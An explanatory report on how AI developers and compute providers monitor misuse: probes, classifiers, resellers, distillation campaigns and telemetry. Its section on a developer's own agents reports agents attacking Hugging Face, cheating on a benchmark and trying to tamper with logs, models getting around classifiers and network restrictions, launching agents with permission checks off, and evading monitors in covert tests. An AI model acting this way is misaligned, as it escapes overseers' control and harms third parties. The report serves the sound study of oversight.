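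The tests so far mostly involved questions and answers. Alfano and colleagues, at the AI developer Reflection AI, studied agents, whose sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their probe for the company's Beam model has a small memory that it updates at every token, so each score also reflects the earlier conversation. They divided 6,282 test sessions into chunks, such as a single request or action, and had a language model label each chunk harmful or harmless.

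| Setting | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 93.1% | 5.44% |
| Stricter | 65.0% | 0.98% |

The stricter setting cut false alarms by four fifths but also lost almost a third of the correct detections. It would still wrongly flag nearly 10,000 of every million harmless sessions like these. False alarms were rarer on ordinary programming work, where even the looser setting flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions from another source.

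At the looser setting, a general-purpose language model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow, whereas the probe had learned from over a million labelled chunks, so this result doesn't show that probes are always better. On isolated requests, all three language models in the study did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

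With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's chips, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. On a separate chip, it reduced output by only 0.6%, but the developer had to provide five chips instead of four.

Alert timing also matters because an agent may do damage before anyone stops it. At the looser setting, the first alert came after the first harmful chunk in 28% of harmful sessions, and another 6% had no alert. The researchers also replayed attacks that had already worked against Beam. If every alert had stopped the attack that triggered it, the estimated success rate would have fallen from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers had not known about the probe and could not adapt to it.

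### Dual-use requests

Dual-use requests, which can come from an attacker or a defender, vary in how ambiguous they are. Alfano and colleagues divide security techniques into those that are always harmless, such as writing a fix for a flaw; those that are always harmful, such as deploying a computer worm; and those that are harmful only if the purpose is malicious, such as scanning a network or testing its defences.

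Kramár and colleagues tested monitors on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The table compares their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Type of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
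| Attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Security professionals would thus face far more false alarms than other users. The researchers accepted this when they set the thresholds, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack. Another developer could reasonably choose different weights and get different error rates.

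Developers can simplify the problem with a rule that does not depend on the user's purpose. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic drew this line because, it says, attackers more commonly search compiled programs, and it accepts that the rule will block some legitimate work. The company also chose a wide safety margin because the model is more capable, so its classifiers still block some harmless requests.

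These blocks are much more frequent for some models and tasks than others. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. However, *Claude Opus 5*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that on one benchmark the classifiers activated in 42% of cases for Fable 5 and 5% for the later Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 0.05% for weapons questions, because a session contains many requests and the newer safeguards cover more subjects.

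Making safeguards visible to users can increase false alarms. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users but later called this the wrong trade-off, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Attackers can test a visible safeguard repeatedly until they find a gap, so Anthropic expected to need a wider safety margin, which would block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

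Published accuracy figures may understate how hard ambiguous cases are to classify. Alfano and colleagues' labelling system applied a series of policy questions to each chunk and left the chunk unlabelled if different plausible answers led to different verdicts. The researchers excluded unlabelled chunks from the test, which is a sensible way to get reliable labels but removes many cases on which reasonable people would disagree. A better classifier may not settle those cases from the text alone, which is one reason developers vet some users in advance.

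### Harm spread over many requests

Even within one conversation, monitors struggle to detect harm that builds up gradually. Kramár and colleagues tested conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns. Their chosen probe missed 26% of these conversations, about three times its miss rate for short attack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

Long prompts cause a separate problem. The simplest probe in the study averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a large body of harmless code barely changes the result. That probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The probe Google chose uses the highest score for any short stretch of text, and it missed 3%.

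This improvement does not help when the harmful steps are in separate conversations. The Beam probe's memory, for example, starts empty in each one. To connect the steps, the developer has to compare requests across the whole account, which brings back the base-rate problem. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an innocent customer that sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of causing at least one alert (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>). Suspending accounts after a single alert would punish many heavy users who have done nothing wrong.

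Waiting for several alerts before acting works better for most customers, but not for security firms. If 6.7% of a firm's harmless questions trigger an alert, as in Google's test, 1,000 questions will produce about 67 alerts. From the count alone, a provider could tell that the customer works in security, but not whether it intends harm. Someone has to check whether the requests together form an attack, and even that fails if the user spreads the work across several accounts or companies.

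Similar limits apply to other forms of inference-time monitoring. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern inference and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them is in commercial use. But those fifteen are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Users who download a model can remove some of its safeguards.

### A developer's own agents

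Developers also run their models internally, as agents that write code, conduct research and take part in tests. This traffic has no outside customer whose identity the developer could check or whose account it could suspend, so the developer has to monitor its own use.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. The investigators report that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Within four hours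 the agents had developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym, a test in which agents turn known software flaws into working attacks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs.

The case shows the risk of monitoring each agent separately. When agents share work, one agent's session may contain only a small part of the plan. The developer needs to compare sessions and store its logs where the agents cannot alter them.

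METR had warned of a related danger before the incident. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and information about how the companies used them. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

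Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5 and reported that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The company reported a similarly low rate for Mythos 5.1, which in very rare cases launched other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic thinks both models were trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal.

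A low rate can still mean many incidents, since 0.01% of 10 million completions is 1,000. The rate also excludes anything the monitor missed. In one test of covert behaviour, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden tasks without detection in 22% of attempts when it did not reason first, and in 13.9% when it did. These figures show that the monitor, which used Opus 4.8, could miss a capable agent that was trying to hide what it was doing. They do not estimate how often such behaviour happens in normal work, because Anthropic had tuned the prompts to bring out the model's best performance.

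Outside investigators can check a developer's account only if the developer lets them in. METR's investigation included six days at OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on July 7 to 13. It did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure in the same way. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters OpenAI had still not disclosed.

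METR wants future investigators to have broader access, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It asks that they be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs of similar incidents.

Both companies have since given outsiders a more lasting role. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors can examine internal activity that checks on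 customers would miss, but the companies still control how much access the assessors get.

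## Resellers, routers and distillation: when the developer cannot see the user

To catch someone who has split an attack into harmless-looking steps, a developer needs to know which requests came from the same person. Intermediaries often hide this. A reseller may send thousands of people's requests through a single account, or spread one company's requests over thousands of accounts. Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese AI companies of using the second method to copy American models. These cases are the main public test of whether developers can detect misuse behind an intermediary.

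### Open and hidden intermediaries

Cloud marketplaces and the larger routers operate openly. OpenRouter offers more than 300 models at the developers' own prices and charges a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary. A developer knows that OpenRouter is a router and can ask it about a suspicious request.

Unauthorised resellers hide how they access the model. According to Huxiu, many register accounts in bulk, resell free credit or split one subscription among several people. Some use *account pools*, which consist mainly of stolen accounts, leaked accounts and discounted subscriptions, and cost 5 to 30% of the official price.

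| Intermediary | What the developer sees | Who may know the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Often nothing, because the cloud company runs the model | The app company, which is the cloud company's customer |
| Router | The router's account, perhaps with a label for each user | The app company, which is the router's customer |
| Unauthorised reseller | One or many accounts, often in other people's names | The reseller, or nobody if it accepts anonymous customers |

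When many people share an account, the developer sees their alerts combined. Suppose 10,000 people each send 100 requests through one reseller's account, and the developer's monitor flags 0.1% of innocent requests. The account will produce about 1,000 false alerts. A user who triggers 20 real alerts would stand out on a personal account, but here adds only 2% to the total. The developer could search the flagged text for a common theme, but it would have to guess which requests came from the same person. Suspending the account would also cut off the other 9,999 people.

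### An audit of unofficial APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *shadow API* as an unauthorised service that sells access with its own credentials, does not disclose its route to the model and bypasses the developer's regional restrictions. Of 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, 92 used language-model APIs, and 21 of those 92 used a shadow API. A wider search of public code found 17 shadow APIs, which had been used in 187 papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the services, and four have since closed.

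Many users of these services are ordinary academics. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where American developers restrict access. The search cannot measure the size of the market because it missed everyone who does not publish code.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers bought access to the same eight models from each of three popular shadow APIs and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. The widely quoted figure of 47.21% is the largest gap they found, in percentage points, for one model on one test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical licensing questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through each shadow API. On average, the three services scored 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 points below the official APIs in mathematics and science, and 15 to 17 points below them in medicine and law.

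Gemini 2.5 Flash nevertheless passed the researchers' identity test on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers supplied the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. Huxiu instead blames extra processing of the answers and limits on computing time. Neither explanation is based on evidence from inside the services.

The identity test sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of model and service, 11 (45.83%) failed the test.

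| What the replies most resembled | Failed combinations |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 |
| A different DeepSeek model from the one advertised | 3 |

Only the first row clearly fits a fraud in which the seller charges for an expensive model and supplies a cheap one. Two of the DeepSeek cases may also be downgrades, because a model that does not reason at length seems to have replaced one that does.

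Some of the matches are doubtful. On two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model that should have done much worse than GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. Yet the two services scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5. On six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the test gave the right verdict 96% of the time and wrongly failed honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, chance errors would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures, but a live service that switches models between requests may be harder to classify.

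If a reseller charges for GPT-5 but substitutes GLM-4, OpenAI never receives the request, so its classifiers cannot examine it. If the reseller does use GPT-5, the classifiers work as usual, but the request appears under an account that may have no connection with the user.

The audit did not find that shadow APIs consistently make models more willing to help with harmful requests. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, perhaps because a weakened model gives less useful answers. The reseller itself may be a greater danger to users. According to Huxiu, *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid and 400 free services and found that nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal decoy Amazon cloud credentials, and one stole cryptocurrency.

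### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
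| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of tools | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A single request could also look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in similar patterns at coordinated times. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other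 customers' requests.

Anthropic did not publish the records behind this evidence, so outsiders cannot check its attributions. It also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so distillation alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic accuses the laboratories of using false accounts and breaking its terms.

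The US government took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models.

In September, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories that Anthropic had named. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), accuses the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

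The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot used and the skills they copied, but does not explain how the agencies traced the requests. Some of its dates also cannot be right. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used either model for later versions of V3, but not in the period stated.

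The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. Scale is weak evidence for this, because the number of exchanges the laboratories collected from Claude, sixteen million, doesn't measure how much those exchanges improved their models.

### What late detection means

A developer cannot take back the answers a distiller has already collected by closing its accounts, so when the developer detects a campaign matters more than whether it eventually identifies the culprit. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still active and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax still obtained more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic describes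 this as an unprecedented view of a campaign, which suggests that it usually learns of them later.

Publicly naming the laboratories did not stop them either, if the joint advisory is correct. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the February announcement. Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

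Distillation should be relatively easy to notice because it takes so many requests. Someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few answers and could get them through a reseller whose other customers are harmless. However, a classifier can refuse a dangerous question without knowing who asked it. A developer has no reason to refuse a request for data analysis unless it can also see the thousands of related requests. Hidden identities therefore matter most when the harm can't be detected from a single exchange.

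The published cases include only the campaigns that Anthropic or the government found, so they do not show what share developers catch.

### Sharing intelligence between providers

A user banned by one developer may move to a competitor. The joint advisory describes companies that spread requests across developers' APIs, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers.

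Companies can see more of such a campaign if they compare records. If the same payment card is used for three accounts at each of five companies, each company may see nothing unusual, but the fifteen accounts together would justify a closer look. Anthropic says other companies' observations of the same actors helped it attribute some of the campaigns, and it now shares technical indicators with AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The White House plans to give American AI companies information about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

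The advisory recommends that companies correlate activity across developers, cloud platforms and resellers. It also suggests signs to look for within one company: new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and individual accounts that send as many requests as a large business. An honest customer, such as a start-up that has just launched a popular app, could show any of these signs.

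The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. This could reduce the damage before the developer is sure enough to ban anyone. But the advisory also reports that distillers test the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. A wrongly suspected customer, who has no reason to run those tests, could rely on a worse answer without knowing it.

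### Labels for hidden users

An intermediary that is willing to help can restore some of the missing information by passing on safety identifiers, which are anonymous labels for an app's users. Vercel's router, AI Gateway, can pass them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also passes them on when a cloud company such as Amazon hosts an OpenAI or Anthropic model. If one provider is unavailable and the router sends the request to another, it sends the label too.

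When OpenAI is highly confident that a labelled user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier completely and cannot currently unblock it, according to its *Safety checks*. For suspected cyber misuse, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a milder restriction, a temporary suspension, which for an individual user follows human review and warnings.

OpenAI still depends on the intermediary to assign labels honestly. It tells customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, because a new account would normally come with a new label. A visitor who has not logged in may have a label that lasts only for that session. A dishonest reseller could give one user many labels or give many users the same label, and OpenAI could not detect this from the labels alone.

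Labels also do little to help companies compare records. If two routers each create a random identifier for the same person, the randomness protects that person's privacy but also means that neither OpenAI nor the routers can tell from the labels that the two users are the same person. To connect the accounts, the companies would need to share other information, such as payment details or connection records.

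### OpenAI's approval rule

Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required companies to get approval before they give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. The rule covers routers and similar gateways, but an app doesn't fall under it just because OpenAI's models power its features. The tutoring company therefore needs no approval for its tutor, but would need it to resell general access to GPT-6.

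Approved intermediaries take on part of the monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), they must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address problems and align enforcement across their services. Huxiu interprets the last duty broadly, to mean that a user banned by one reseller should also lose access at others. Privacy-preserving labels alone would not make that possible.

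OpenAI used to review its customers' apps individually, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them and relied on monitoring instead. The new rule brings back advance approval for a much smaller group of companies, each of which may serve thousands of others.

Unauthorised resellers were already breaking OpenAI's terms, so another prohibition may not deter them, but the rule may make them easier to find. Once OpenAI knows which accounts belong to approved routers, it has more reason to investigate any other account that seems to serve many users. A reseller could respond by posing as an ordinary app, and the policy leaves OpenAI to judge when an app's feature amounts to direct access.

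The same policy forbids customers to use OpenAI's models or outputs to train substitutes for them. The ban covers indirect help, such as grading another model's answers or choosing its training data, and applies even if someone else trains the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also prohibits distillation without permission, along with unauthorised resale and services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Developers can close an account for breaking these rules, but they still have to find out what happened to the outputs.

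Huxiu sees commercial motives behind OpenAI's approval rule. Cheap resellers take customers from OpenAI, and approval would give it lasting influence over their prices, customer information and safeguards, while shifting some monitoring costs onto the resellers. Huxiu expects established companies such as OpenRouter to benefit, because a costly approval process would keep out smaller competitors. Huxiu acknowledges that part of this argument is speculation. OpenAI could want both more revenue and better monitoring, and the same action often serves both. Whether it approves resellers that have strong safeguards but undercut its prices would show more about its priorities.

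The conflict between approval and anonymity is clearest at b.ai, a service the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. Customers can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu reports that b.ai had more than 2 million users by early July and argues that the service must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. b.ai also offers Claude, Gemini and Chinese models, and Huxiu thinks many people who lost access to GPT through resellers would switch to another model on the same service instead of going to OpenAI directly.

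### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic has taken a different approach, based on who owns the customer. In an earlier update, it barred organisations controlled by companies in places where it does not offer Claude, such as China, wherever those organisations operated. This included any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. One reason was that such customers might use Claude to develop competing models through distillation.

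A revised version of Anthropic's policy took effect on November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it bars an organisation that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing policy. A Singapore company would be barred if a Chinese shareholder owned 60% of it, or owned 40% and controlled it in practice.

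The ownership rule closes a gap that location checks leave open, because a subsidiary in Singapore can have a local address, payment card and internet connection. But the gateway's technical records don't show who owns a company, so Anthropic must rely on corporate documents, outside investigation or the customer's own statements. Control without majority ownership may not appear in any public register.

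The ownership test is even harder to apply behind an intermediary, whose own owners may pass it. Anthropic therefore also forbids customers to give end users access that would break its regional rules, which leaves the intermediary to find out who those users are. An honest cloud company or router can ask its customers who owns them, but a reseller that already runs thousands of fraudulent accounts has no reason to. Anthropic would have to detect those accounts before it could apply the rule.

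## What compute providers can see without reading their customers' data

A compute provider can use its billing and maintenance records to estimate how large a job is and often to tell whether it is training or inference, but it learns almost nothing about what the model is for. A customer who hides from a developer behind front companies or bulk accounts still cannot hide the use of ten thousand chips from the compute provider.

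### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A compute provider acting as a securer protects the building, the hardware and the network to stop outsiders from stealing a model's parameters. Heim and colleagues think that current measures stop most opportunistic attackers if the customer also follows good practice. These measures are almost certainly too weak against a government-backed hacking group.

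A provider acting as a record keeper stores the information it already collects about customers and their use of the chips. It does not have to analyse these records or routinely send them to the government. Investigators could ask for them after an incident to find out who trained or ran a particular model. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), American cloud companies have no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

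A verifier checks what the customer has declared. If a customer claims to be running a weather simulation on 10,000 chips, the provider can compare the chips' activity with that claim and ask for an explanation if they do not match, as banks do with unusual transactions. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

As enforcers, compute providers can already slow or cut off a customer's whole account. They cannot yet switch off one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because they cannot tell which model is which. Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification because a provider may need to act on a police tip, and a violation the provider finds itself may call for a regulator's investigation instead of a shutdown.

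### What the provider already records

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several more. They found that providers already hold most of the information these roles require.

| Information | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details and IP addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, much of it |
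| Number and type of chips, and hours rented | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working together, and in what pattern | Yes, but the job will probably run more slowly |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory (only some providers collect this) | How hard the chips are working | Yes, but the job will probably run more slowly |
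| Code, training data and settings | What the model is learning | Providers do not normally look |

Training and inference produce different patterns of power use and network traffic because training involves more steps. In both, the model processes its input in a *forward pass*, but training adds a *backward pass*, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chips must then share their results before continuing, and their power use falls briefly while they communicate. In a large training run, this cycle repeats about once a second for weeks. Thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange huge amounts of data with each other but very little with the internet.

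Inference is less regular because requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch it is processing and removing those it has finished.

### How accurately software can recognise training

Early results were encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers mostly generated such data themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

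In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used more varied hardware and also tried to fool their own classifier. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The classifier used only nine readings that the chips report once a second, including temperature, power and memory use. It classified 98.2% of 30-second recordings correctly and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the recordings of other work as training.

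That error rate would be a serious problem for a provider that classified every job, but a provider can ignore jobs too small to matter. If 50 customers have enough chips for a very large training run and all of them are running inference, a 3.06% error rate means one or two false alarms, and the provider can ask those customers what they are doing.

Customers who disguise their work are harder to catch. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. In the last round, the attacker could study the previous classifier's inner workings. The retrained classifier caught between 43% and 87% of these attacks when it had not been trained on the method used. It caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread training over several chips, partly because the chips' communication revealed them.

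The largest machines in these tests had eight chips. A run on thousands of chips should leave more traces, but the tests did not measure the classifier's accuracy at that scale.

### Estimating the size of a training run

To estimate the size of a job, a provider multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the total is

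10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

This is about three times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but less than a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP above which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run. The government revoked the order in January 2025. The order's separate rule for large clusters would not have covered this one either, because it applied only above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or 100,000 of these chips.

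An invoice gives the provider every term in the formula except utilisation. Even at 100% utilisation, the job could not have exceeded 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the invoice alone rules out a run above the old American threshold. It cannot prove that the customer crossed the European one, because the customer might have left the chips idle for much of the time or trained ten models of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each. To distinguish these cases, the provider needs measurements from the machines, such as how busy the chips were and which of them exchanged data.

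Invoices are even less informative about the largest customers. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI. A customer that rents 100,000 chips for a year could exceed either threshold many times over, and the provider could not tell from the bill when one training run ended and the next began.

Estimates of compute use also depend on the assumptions used. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Multiplying those figures by a speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per chip gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator that wants comparable reports would have to specify which chip speeds and measure of utilisation providers should use.

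### Splitting a run between providers

If the customer rents 2,500 chips from each of four providers instead of 10,000 from one, each provider calculates about 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and correctly reports a job below the European threshold. The four jobs still total 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The customer could run the four parts at the same time, with the clusters regularly exchanging model updates, or use the providers one after another, taking the partly trained model from each to the next. Researchers call this *compute structuring*, after the splitting of cash deposits.

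In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers pool their records. Each provider would check a job's total computation, its speed and how fast its machines can exchange data. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as potentially training. The threshold for total computation must be far below the legal one to detect the parts of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10<sup>24</sup>. Each quarter of the example run would exceed that figure, even though no provider would have to report its quarter under the European threshold.

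A central body would then combine the records for each customer. It would add up jobs that ran one after another, and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the combined size or speed was high enough, it would ask for an inspection. The records could use an identifier instead of the customer's name, but all providers would need to use the same identifier for the same customer.

The method resists disguise because adding fake activity to a job does not reduce the computation, speed or communication that the training needs. The low thresholds will flag some innocent jobs, but Seferis and Fist accept this because few companies can afford computing on this scale, so inspectors would have few cases to check.

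Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, that all of them identify their customers, and that they share records across borders. They did not test the method on real clusters. The method combines jobs by customer, so someone who used a different front company at each provider could defeat that step unless the providers discovered the common owner or noticed the data moving between clusters.

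Such data transfers are becoming harder to spot. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers can also vary the timing to break up a regular pattern. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently. (Spreading the work over private machines would avoid the providers altogether.)

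A developer may be able to stay below the threshold without splitting a run. Ansari reports that a developer can fine-tune an existing model or reuse parts of other models. The provider then measures only the new computation and cannot tell how much computation went into the model the customer started with.

### Why size does not reveal purpose

The same 10,000 chips could train a model to design vaccines or one to design toxins. The two jobs could take the same time, draw the same power and have the same communication pattern, because the difference is in the data. The revoked American order set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a provider could not have checked compliance from its usual records.

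Thresholds therefore use computing power as a proxy for risk, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The proxy becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that developers need about a third as much computation each year to reach the same level of ability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would take about 10<sup>24</sup> in just over two years. A regulator could lower the threshold, but providers would then have to report many more harmless jobs.

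Inference is even harder to interpret. The amount of compute used in a training run at least gives some indication of how capable the model may become. Heim and colleagues explain that the amount used for inference indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast they run. A large total may mean only that the service is popular.

Producing one harmful answer takes very little computation. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to process or generate a token, or 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> for an answer of 1,000 tokens. One H100 running at 40% utilisation can do that in half a second. A provider that sees only power use and chip-hours cannot pick out that half second from millions of ordinary requests.

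Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. Developers often train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, so part of the training is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers work only while the two leave different traces, and that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

### How concentrated AI computing is

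Pooling records is practical only if a few companies own most of the chips. The five largest owners' combined share, 71% at the end of 2025, comes from Epoch AI's data on chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Google is the largest owner. It holds around a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and its own chips supply about three quarters of that, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

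*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud companies have 63% of the market for large-scale infrastructure. The supply chain for chips is far more concentrated. TSMC does 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and ASML makes all the machines for the most advanced method of printing chips.

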